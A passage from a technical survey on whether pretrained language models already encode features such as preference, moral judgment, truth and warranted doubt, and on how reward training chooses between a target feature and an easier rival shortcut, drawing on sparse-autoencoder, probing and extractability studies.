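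This test can mislead for a feature like $w$. Suppose the representation encodes correctness $c$ along one direction and admitted doubt $u$ along another. One latent could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-u)$, which is 1 for an unhedged right answer and 0 otherwise. Another could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-c)$, which is 1 for a hedged wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Their sum is $w$, so a linear probe on these two latents would be right every time, even though a scalar head on $h$ could not compute $w$. The encoder is a hidden layer, so it can combine $c$ and $u$ just as a hidden layer in the probe can. Before building an ordinary reward model, a developer should confirm a sparse result with a linear probe on $h$.

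### Reward models built on sparse features

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an advance check with sparse features. It keeps the language model frozen and uses its features from before reward training. But the models (Gemma 2 at two sizes and Llama 3.1 8B) are post-trained, and post-training often includes human preferences, so these features may not come from pretraining alone.

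For each of three tasks, Liu and colleagues used about 1,000 preference pairs to choose latents and train a head. They computed how often each latent is active on preferred and on rejected replies, and kept the 128 with the largest difference in each direction. The head takes the projections $h \cdot d_j$ of the representation onto the decoder directions of these 256 latents, rather than the latents' activations, and passes them through one hidden layer. On Gemma 2 9B, this was the most accurate reward model on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and it beat most of the others on two safety datasets. The competing reward models were built by fine-tuning the language model on the same small amount of data.

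The comparisons between different inputs to the head are more informative for an advance check:

| Input to the head, Gemma 2 9B | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the chosen latents | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto the chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole representation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

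Choosing directions with the autoencoder adds only 1.4 to 2.9 points over choosing them at random, and using the whole representation does at least as well. The frozen model clearly contains enough information to rank these pairs, and an autoencoder isn't needed to show this. The scores are far above the 61.5 percent that Kirin's linear probe reaches on HH-RLHF, probably in part because pairs that differ in safety or truth have clearer answers than pairs from general conversation. None of the four rows is for a text-only classifier, so vocabulary could account for some of the accuracy.

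Liu and colleagues also used the rewards to filter training data for a policy. Here the sparse version did better than the whole representation, by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on Red-Teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. They think the chosen directions generalize better to the policy's own replies, which differ from the training pairs. If so, sparse features would help with one of the harder measures of success. But the evidence is weak, because a score based on a thousand test examples has a standard error of more than a point, and each result is the best of five rounds of training.

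The reward model SARM uses features learned before preference training, but the evidence about what those features mean comes from after it. Zhang and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on web text, using the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They then removed all the layers above that one, froze the encoder, and put a linear head on the latents, so that $r(x) = \sum_i w_i z_i$. The layers below the encoder were still trained on 80,000 preference pairs. This changes the representations that the encoder receives, so a latent may no longer respond to what it responded to before. The descriptions of the latents come from the finished reward model, after this change.

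On RewardBench 2, which tests reward models in six categories, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. More than two thirds of the lead over Skywork comes from the "Ties" category, and SARM scores lower than Skywork on safety and factuality. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the learned dictionary matters in this design. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a plain linear head on the same middle layer with the same training, which would isolate the benefit of sparsity.

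SARM makes it easier to see what a reward depends on. The latent labeled "calculations and programming" has a weight of $+8.0 \times 10^{-4}$, slightly more than the $+7.1 \times 10^{-4}$ of "ethical considerations". The model may reward text that looks technical whether or not it is correct, a rival feature few people would have thought to list. The weight alone doesn't prove this, because the latent might be active mainly on correct answers. One test would be to compare right and wrong answers that look equally technical.

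In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained their autoencoder on the activations of a finished reward model, so their work does not test representations before reward training. They looked for latents that respond differently to chosen and rejected replies, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept 32 with the highest rating. In a separate test on 500 random latents, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people for more than 80 percent and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale.

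To test the 32 latents, Shi and colleagues scored every training pair with them, reversed the labels of the top 5 percent, and trained a new reward model. In the one-billion-parameter version, accuracy on safety fell from 92.3 to 71.8 percent, while accuracy on general chat rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3 percent. Reversing a random 5 percent left safety accuracy at 92.8 percent. The latents evidently pick out the pairs from which the reward model learns about safety. The method doesn't require a finished reward model, so a developer could try the same ranking with a base model's latents before training, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

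### Sparse probes against plain ones

A developer who already has labels can instead train a linear probe on the whole representation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared such probes with probes on sparse features across more than a hundred classification tasks, including settings with few examples, noisy labels or test data unlike the training data. Sparse probes did better on some tasks but had no consistent advantage. The tasks concern general properties of text rather than rewards, and they vary a lot in how well they distinguish the methods. On several, every method scores above 0.95, while on another the scores range from 0.55 to 0.86.

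*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a large advantage for sparse features on a different problem, in which a classifier has to tell altered pairs of replies from the originals. It studies four finished reward models, so this is not an advance check either. The paper takes pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and alters them, without changing their meaning, until the ranking flips. In one method, GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the parts of each reply that the score is most sensitive to.

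On the reworded HH-RLHF pairs, a classifier trained on a Skywork reward model's raw hidden states was 50.9 percent accurate, while the same kind of classifier trained on sparse latents was 94.6 percent accurate. The sparse classifier's accuracy depended partly on which model reworded the pairs. When GPT-4o reworded the training pairs and Claude reworded the test pairs, the sparse classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for the classifier on raw hidden states.

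The latents are computed from the hidden states, so any information they contain was already there. Their advantage may come from being computed for each token before averaging, whereas the paper averages the raw hidden states directly. Suppose two tokens have the values $+1$ and $-1$ along some direction. Their average is 0, the same as for two tokens with the value 0. Applying a ReLU before averaging gives 0.5 and 0, which distinguishes the two cases. The paper's extra baselines, which include a linear probe and a classifier on the main directions of variation, also start from averaged hidden states. A better control would apply a ReLU to random directions at each token before averaging. Without that control, the result doesn't show that the advantage comes from the learned dictionary.

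### Good reasoning, or a finished answer

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which sparse features appeared to mark good reasoning. The researchers took 2,000 solutions that models had written during reinforcement learning, half with high rewards and half with low ones, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on Llama 3.1 8B's representations of them. This resembles an advance check because Llama 3.1 8B is a pretrained model rather than a finished reward model, although the researchers used rewards to choose the texts.

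They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close examples lie to their own class and to the other class. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the classes overlap completely. The score was 0.005 with all the latents, and 0.79 after they kept only the latents that distinguish the classes and arranged the examples in a plane. Much of this increase is circular, because they used the same examples to choose the latents and to measure separation.

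The labels were also easy to predict from the form of the text. A classifier based on words and short phrases reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Three simple cues (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer) reached 0.70, though results varied widely between folds. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly track whether a solution is complete. Measuring how much of the separation remains among solutions with a boxed answer would test this more directly.

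Nagilla and colleagues also tried a public autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text. It gave a silhouette of 0.012, and even the 50 latents that differed most gave only 0.02. This is strong evidence against the 0.79, but weaker evidence that the pretrained model doesn't represent good reasoning. A silhouette depends on distances across all the latents, so it can be close to zero even when a linear probe could separate the classes along one direction. They report no such probe.

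The same confusion could easily arise with the reward for warranted doubt. If the examples came from real conversations instead of a balanced script, a latent that seemed to mark warranted doubt might instead respond to hedging words or longer replies. GPT-4o might still label it "careful about uncertainty", since that would fairly describe the texts.

### Are single neurons good enough?

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether autoencoders are needed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood directly. For example, a famous neuron in an early image model responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. The article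 also reports objections from Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models.

If Cammarata is right, a base model already has a dictionary. Each neuron in the layers concerned adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the representation, just as an autoencoder adds $z_i d_i$. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore respond to many kinds of text and still have a fairly consistent effect.

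*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also finds that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In the model tested, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per token in the relevant parts of each layer raised the prediction loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the loss within the same rise. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A feature in a large model may therefore depend on many neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

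*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) contains the most relevant test for an advance check. Shone and Dunlap detect harmful text using neurons chosen from descriptions and example texts, without training a classifier on labels. The neurons generally do better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A linear probe is therefore still the better tool for a target feature that a developer can label. Neurons, like latents, are more useful for finding rival features that nobody has labeled yet.

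Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits the assumption that light training mostly draws out what is already there. But the fine-tuned models had learned things like hidden triggers and broadly harmful behavior, so the result is evidence about fine-tuning in general, not about rewards.

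## Which human-relevant variables have been found in pretrained language models?

A chat model has already learned from people's preferences, so if it encodes honesty or harm, the feature may come from that training instead of from pretraining. The most informative results for an advance check therefore come from models that have had no instruction tuning or preference training. Such results exist for overall preference, moral judgment, truth and sentiment, and the scores differ widely.

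### Overall preference

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes to tell chosen replies from rejected ones, both in models that had only been pretrained and in versions tuned on preferences. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the probe scores the chosen reply higher, before and after preference tuning.

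| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 / 57.7 | 62.6 / 62.8 | 77.7 / 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 / 61.0 | 60.2 / 62.3 | 79.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 / 59.4 | 62.1 / 60.0 | 75.3 / 76.3 |

Tuning changes no score by more than 2.1 points, which is within the margins of error, so most of the signal was probably present before tuning. The HH-RLHF scores are also consistent with the corrected figure of about 61 percent that Kirin found in a post-trained model.

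Probe scores depend much more on the dataset than on the model. People compared the replies in HH-RLHF, whereas GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback and Nectar, so the highest scores are for predicting GPT-4's preferences. Length may explain part of the Nectar result, because the probe tends to make mistakes on pairs whose replies differ in length. Memorized labels probably don't explain it, because a probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, still reaches 78.3 percent.

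Galatolo and Beloucif argue that the probes' 60 percent accuracy is close to the ceiling on HH-RLHF, where two annotators agree on about 63 percent of pairs. Whether they are right depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the more popular reply in every pair, two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is about 0.63 when $p$ is 0.75, in which case a perfect predictor of the popular choice would match 75 percent of the labels, about 15 points more than the probes do. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 63 percent, and the probes are about 3 points below it.

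Accuracy peaks in the middle to later layers, around layer 15 of 28 in Qwen 3 0.6B. A reward head takes its input from the last layer, where the signal is often somewhat weaker.

Even a probe this weak can reduce the number of human labels needed. Galatolo and Beloucif gave pretrained models some instruction tuning, without preference data, and fitted a probe to 500 labeled pairs from HH-RLHF. They used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs, then trained the models on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A judge model compared the resulting models with ones trained by DPO on human labels. Training on the probe's labels won for four of five models against 500 human labels, and for four of five against 1,000, but lost for all five against 2,500. Because the study used DPO, its results are evidence only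 about fine-tuning on preferences and not about reward models.

In a comparison closer to reward training, they fine-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B as a classifier on the same 500 labels. It scored 56.5 percent on HH-RLHF and 57.2 on UltraFeedback, below the linear probe's 57.7 and 62.1. On Nectar it scored 85.5, ten points above the probe, so training can exceed a linear probe's score. When asked which reply was better, the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B scored within half a point of chance on all three datasets, so prompting would not have revealed what the probe found. The 14B version reached 89.9 percent on Nectar when asked, but only 47.2 on HH-RLHF.

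Post-training may also remove preferences that differ from those it teaches. In the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the average representations of chosen and rejected replies from PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, are far apart. In the post-trained version, they are much closer together. If this holds up, a developer who wants a reward for an underrepresented group should check the pretrained model as well as the chat model. But the distance between averages is a poor guide to how accurately a probe can tell chosen replies from rejected ones. Galatolo and Beloucif report distances of 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations on the three standard datasets. Along a single direction, a gap that large would let a simple threshold correctly sort at least about 90 percent of replies, but the probes are far less accurate.

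*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reports much higher scores on UltraFeedback, but it starts from public post-trained models. It probes every layer of three models before and after six kinds of preference training. Before this training, the best layers score 76.6 percent in SmolLM3 3B, 84.4 in Llama 3.2 3B and 89.0 in Qwen3 4B. KTO, which learns from single replies marked as good or bad, raises these scores to between 92 and 97 percent. DPO lowers them by about four points in Llama and Qwen, and PPO and SimPO leave them almost unchanged in all three models.

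These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 60 to 63 percent in the table. The leak between training and test data that inflated Kirin's first linear probe may have affected them too, since the paper doesn't say whether the mirrored rows of each pair were kept together. The methods also use different versions of the dataset, so part of KTO's gain may come from its examples. DPO and SimPO share a version, and in Llama the probe scores 80.3 percent after DPO and 84.6 percent after SimPO. The training method therefore seems to make some difference to how well the probe can read preference, even if the scores themselves are too high.

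### Right and wrong

The highest moral scores come from a method that uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four purely pretrained models: Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. They used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that labels a set of claims as true or false without any human labels. It looks for the labels $y_i$ of the claims $x_i$ that maximize

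$$\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled claims}\big)$$

minus a penalty for contradictions, such as accepting both "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A". The algorithm starts with a few random labels, proposes changes one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the total rises. If the model has a concept of wrongness, labels that follow the concept should help to predict one another. Human labels come in only at the end, to score the result.

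On 2,024 everyday judgments from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM was at least 81 percent accurate with every model, while Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance when asked directly. On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, ICM raised accuracy on commonsense cases from 65 to 86 percent for Llama 8B and from 67 to 96 percent for Mistral. On questions of duty and justice, it raised Llama 8B's accuracy from about 58 to 80 percent. Asking a pretrained model directly can evidently miss much of what it has learned.

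However, ICM does not test whether a variable can be read out linearly. It can also find any other pattern that makes the labels predictable, though the high agreement with human labels suggests that it mostly found the intended one here. ETHICS was public years before these models were released, so their pretraining data may have included some of the answers.

Alizadeh and colleagues also provide direct evidence on rewards. They had ICM label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a reward model on them, used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples, and trained a final reward model on all of them. Its accuracy on held-out judgments was 71 to 75 percent, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A policy trained on the final reward model won 71.7 percent of comparisons with a policy trained on the human-label reward. Held-out accuracy would not have predicted so large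 a difference between the policies.

The most careful test of moral meaning in activations is in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which used purely pretrained OLMo models. When two sentences differ in one loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted"), a linear probe on an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B is 96 percent accurate, but a word-count classifier reaches 86 percent. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 pairs, of four types, in which milder words change the meaning of an act, such as lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. He trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth. On the final model, the probe was 84.8 percent accurate, compared with 59.8 percent for word counts.

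A word-count classifier is a weak baseline for this transfer test because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, while a language model's word vectors probably place them close together. A general direction for unpleasant words might explain some of the transfer. The signal is strongest in the middle layers, which suggests the model does more than look up words. A stricter test would cross two actions with two targets. Rewarding the innocent and punishing the guilty are right, and swapping the targets makes both wrong, so neither the action nor the target alone predicts the label. The warranted-doubt feature $w$ has the same structure.

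Reblitz-Richardson also followed OLMo-2 1B through its early training and found that loaded words become readable from its representations after about 2 billion tokens. Transfer between sentence types rises more slowly and levels off at around 19 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the final model's training text.

Some moral concerns are easier to read from a model's representations than others. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pretrained models and their post-trained versions, using a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they took about 200 short scenarios and found the direction from the average representation of contrasting scenarios to that of scenarios about the concern. They then measured how far human-labeled Reddit posts lie along that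 direction, using posts about ordinary social norms as the baseline.

All 35 combinations of model and concern showed some separation, but the lowest were barely above an AUROC of 0.55. The median gap was 0.39 standard deviations for authority and 0.24 for loyalty. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.61 and 0.57. On the same assumption, the largest gap, 0.71 for sanctity in Qwen2.5 7B, corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.69. Choosing the best layer for each combination inflates the figures somewhat. But moving from written scenarios to Reddit is a hard test, and a trained probe might do better than a difference of averages.

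Post-training widened the gap for care in Llama 3.1 8B by 0.35 but narrowed all five gaps in Qwen2.5 7B, so these variables are not always easier to read from the chat version of a model. Pushing representations along the directions changed answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases across all the models. The directions therefore influence the models' output and are not just a by-product.

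### Truth and harm

The representation of truthfulness seems to survive post-training well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness is highly similar in pretrained and post-trained versions of a model, and that a direction from one version can be used to change the other. This is encouraging for the correctness part of the running example, but a developer would still need to confirm that the direction separates right answers from wrong ones when half of the answers begin with a hedge.

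The direction for refusal, by contrast, differs between the two versions and transfers poorly from the pretrained model. Refusal is a behavior that chat models learn, whereas harmfulness is a property of a request or a reply. A pretrained model could encode that a request is harmful without having a direction for refusing it, so a probe for refusal is a poor substitute for a probe for harm. Liu and colleagues' high scores on safety pairs don't show whether pretraining alone is enough, because their models were post-trained.

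Alizadeh and colleagues tested one kind of harm, prejudice, in purely pretrained models. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 claims, such as the claim that poor people have the right to own property. When asked directly, the pretrained models were wrong on 12.0 percent of the claims and the chat models on 9.9 percent. ICM's labels for the pretrained models were wrong on 4.1 percent. Some of the errors may describe an unjust world rather than reflect prejudice, since all the models did better when the claim said that a group *should* have the right.

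### Why some variables are easier to read

One likely cause is how often the relevant things occur together in pretraining text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this for facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. They took the representation $s$ of the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer and the representation $o$ from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"), and asked whether a single linear map works for all musicians:

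$$o \approx W s + b .$$

They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit a subject's representation so that the model would name a different object, such as a guitar for Miles Davis. The score is the share of edits that work.

Across 24 relations, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occur in the same stretch of training text, and less with how often subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) occur overall. Relations nearly always scored over 0.9 once their average number of joint occurrences passed a threshold, whether they reached it early or late in training. The threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Some relations became linear below it. The threshold appears to fall as model size increases, but three models are too few to be sure.

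A model can contain a rare fact that is hard to read with a linear method. The names of stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B names the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but the linear map works for only 44 percent of edits.

This evidence is correlational and concerns pretraining in general, not rewards. A map from one representation to another also differs from a probe for a yes-or-no feature, so the thresholds don't carry over directly. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations to later work, and it isn't obvious which words to count for a variable like fairness. Still, the result suggests that the test questions in the running example should include both capital cities and obscure facts. "Australia" and "Canberra" occur together very often, so a probe for $w$ that uses only capital cities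 might do well and then fail on obscure facts, where warranted doubt matters most.

Developers without the pretraining data cannot count occurrences. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate the counts from the linear maps. After they fitted their estimator on OLMo, its estimates of how often an object appeared in GPT-J's data were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for guessing the average. Its estimates of joint occurrences, which the thresholds require, were barely better than the baseline.

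### Feelings and wellbeing

Sentiment is among the easiest variables to read. Reblitz-Richardson's probe on early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B distinguishes "excellent food" from "terrible food" with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for word counts. Galatolo and Beloucif report accuracies above 70 percent for most of the African languages they tested, up to 84 percent for Mozambican Portuguese, but only 58 to 60 percent for Amharic. They attribute the low Amharic accuracy to its different script, though a shortage of Amharic text in pretraining could also explain it.

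Judging how pleasant an experience is for someone is harder. The utilitarian part of ETHICS includes questions such as whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if a younger brother giggles throughout or if it tires him enough to take a nap. ICM reached only 60 percent on these questions with Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, the lowest scores of any moral category. It reached 82 percent with Llama 70B, which scored 76 percent when asked directly, so the low scores may be mainly due to the small size of the other models.

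Neither test measures whether a reply leaves the reader better off. That depends on the reader's situation and on what happens after the conversation, and the text may reveal little about either. A reward for wellbeing should sometimes score unwelcome medical advice above pleasant reassurance, but a probe for positive sentiment would rank the reassurance higher.

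## When two features fit the reward data, which one does training pick up?

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that whether training uses a target feature or its rival depends on how easily the model can extract the target compared with the rival, and on how often the rival appears without the target in the training data. Their experiments, and a later repeat with reinforcement learning, concern fine-tuning in general. Tests on reward models are newer and cover only parts of the hypothesis.

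The question began with an error BERT makes after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another. It classifies "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words. This shortcut usually works on the training data, where 90 percent of the examples with this kind of overlap were real implications. But probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90 percent accuracy, so the model already encoded the information for a better rule but didn't use it.

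### Four kinds of example

Call the target feature $t$ and the rival $s$. The label always equals $t$, and the two features divide all possible examples into four partitions. With $w$ (confidence that fits the answer) as the target and hedging words as the rival, the four replies about Australia fill one partition each:

| Partition | $t$ | $s$ | Label | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | "I'm not sure, but I think Sydney." |
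| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | "Sydney." |
| Rival-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | "I'm not sure, but I think Canberra." |
| Target-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | "Canberra." |

Lovering and colleagues train on equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples and then add some rival-only ones. The evidence against the rival is their share of the training data $D$:

$$p = \frac{|D_{\text{rival-only}}|}{|D|}.$$

Target-only examples never appear in training. When $p = 0$, the two features fit the data equally well, as with the preference pairs from very hard questions. Hedged right answers to easy questions would raise $p$. (Preference data come in pairs, so the equivalent of a rival-only example is a pair in which only the rejected reply has the rival feature.)

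The ratio of the two description lengths, $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$, measures relative extractability. It is above 1 when the target is easier to extract. The invented code lengths used earlier, 430 bits for hedging words and 715 for $w$, give a ratio of 0.60. The hypothesis is that a model needs less evidence before it relies on the target when this ratio is higher.

Lovering and colleagues computed description length with the online code that Voita and Titov introduced for probes, but they fine-tuned the whole network each time. Their result therefore measures how quickly a pretrained model can learn to detect a feature, not how well a probe can read the feature from fixed representations. Training a probe on a frozen model takes less compute, but these experiments don't validate it as a substitute.

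### From number sequences to grammar

The first test used a small recurrent network with no pretraining. It classified sequences of ten numbers, and the rival was always the presence of the number 2. For the easiest target, the presence of the number 1, the ratio was slightly above 1, and the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of its 200,000 training sequences were rival-only. For the hardest target, whether the first and last numbers match, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the rival even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. The other two targets had ratios of 0.002 or less, so the test doesn't cover ratios between 0.002 and about 1.

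The language test covers more of the range. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One dataset used the rule that "ever" needs a negation in the right position. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" obeys the rule, and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" breaks it, although both contain a negation. The target was whether the sentence obeys the rule, and the rival was whether it contains a negation at all. In total, 20 datasets paired this rule and two others with rivals such as sentence length, tense or the presence of particular words. Each began with 2,000 examples, and the rival-only share ranged from 0 to 50 percent.

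For each dataset and model, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). The rank correlation between the target's relative extractability and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract. When the target was clearly easier to extract than the rival, the models used it even at $p = 0$, where nothing in the data favored it. The correlation is weakest for GPT-2, the model most like those that developers now turn into reward models.

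Part of the correlation comes from the experimental design. Target-only sentences are hard to write for these grammar rules, so the researchers measured $\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ by training a classifier to tell rival-only examples from "both" examples. Fine-tuning has to learn almost exactly this distinction from the rival-only examples, so a feature with a high $\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ will tend to need more of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rival's description length alone correlates with the evidence needed at −0.71 for BERT, compared with 0.44 for the target's alone. The rival's description length is also the better predictor for RoBERTa and GPT-2, though not for T5. A developer who probes only for the target may therefore miss the more informative measurement.

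The 20 datasets are also less independent than they look, because they share three grammar rules and a few rival features. Lovering and colleagues don't claim that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Testing that would require changing extractability and measuring the effect. They do propose that a representation encodes a feature well enough when the feature is as available to the model as surface features of the text, such as which words occur. By that standard, a check before training would compare the target feature with its rivals rather than test whether the target's probe reaches a fixed accuracy.

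### How much evidence is a harder feature worth?

A rough calculation shows how extractability and evidence can trade off. Suppose a reward follows hedging words and is wrong about a share $p$ of the labels. Correcting its mistakes costs

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per label. A reward that follows $w$ avoids this cost but takes more bits to learn. Over $n$ examples, $w$ gives the shorter total description when

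$$n\,H(p) > \mathrm{MDL}(t) - \mathrm{MDL}(s).$$

With the invented code lengths, the right-hand side is $715 - 430 = 285$ bits. If 1 percent of 1,600 examples contradict the hedging rule, encoding the mistakes takes 129 bits, and the hedging rule is still the shorter description. At 5 percent, encoding them takes 458 bits, and $w$ is shorter. The two descriptions are equally long at about 2.7 percent, or 43 examples.

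If the dataset grows to 16,000 examples and learning $w$ still takes 285 extra bits, the tipping point falls to 0.17 percent, or 27 examples. On this account, the number of counterexamples matters more than their share of the data. The grammar experiments can't test this because their training sets were all similar in size.

Neural networks don't explicitly search for the shortest description of their labels, so the calculation is only a guide. But the inequality depends on the difference between the two description lengths, which fits the grammar experiments, where that difference predicted the evidence needed about as well as the ratio did (−0.84 for BERT and −0.74 for T5).

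The preference loss is another reason to expect training to pick up a rival feature that is easy to learn when counterexamples are rare. Once a reward based on hedging words scores the chosen reply 4 points higher, the loss on that pair is 0.018. Such pairs then do little to move the model toward $w$, and only the few pairs that contradict the hedging reward still have large gradients.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

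Cruz and colleagues asked whether the pattern holds when a language model learns from a reward instead of from labels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews, and a feature of the prompt decided what the model should write. If the target feature was there, positive text earned a high reward; otherwise negative text did. With prompt $x$, continuation $y$ and a ready-made classifier $M$ that scores how positive a text is, the reward before rescaling was

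$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=1,\\ -M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=0.\end{cases}$$

The reward function was fixed and correct, so the experiment shows which feature a policy learns from a good reward. It does not show which feature a reward model learns from preferences.

The prompts contained pairs of artificial features chosen to differ in extractability. The last column shows the rival-only share that GPT-2 needed before it earned a high reward on rival-only prompts:

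| Target | Rival | $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Rating of 6/10 or more | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0 |

Two other tasks, with ratios of 1.33 and 1.58, also needed no rival-only prompts. The order of the tasks is what the hypothesis predicts, and when the dash and the spaces swap roles as target and rival, the requirement for rival-only prompts moves from one extreme to the other. However, there are few tasks, and none of the features resembles honesty or harm.

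The threshold of 0.5 probably overstates what GPT-2 learned about counting spaces. At that threshold, half the training prompts are rival-only, a quarter are "neither" and a quarter are "both", so a policy of always writing negative text is right for 75 percent of them. In this task, the reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply when $p$ was high, as it would under that policy. GPT-2 may have stopped using the dash without ever learning to use the target feature.

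More evidence against the rival also raised the reward on target-only prompts in the rating task, but not in most of the tasks with hard targets. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may learn a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt it sees and have no rule for the fourth. This would be a serious problem for the uncertainty reward, because its target-only reply, "Canberra.", is the best of the four. Adding hedged right answers could teach a reward model to mark those answers down without teaching it to prefer the plain one, so the training pairs should include both hedged and plain right answers.

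Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the policy failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, because they judged that training hadn't converged. This filter makes the method look more dependable than it is, although developers also discard failed runs in practice. The filter also keeps policies that always write negative text, since they do well on "neither" prompts. A larger version of GPT-2 gave similar results, but the researchers reused the description lengths measured on the small version instead of measuring them again.

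### Planted rivals and random labels in reward models

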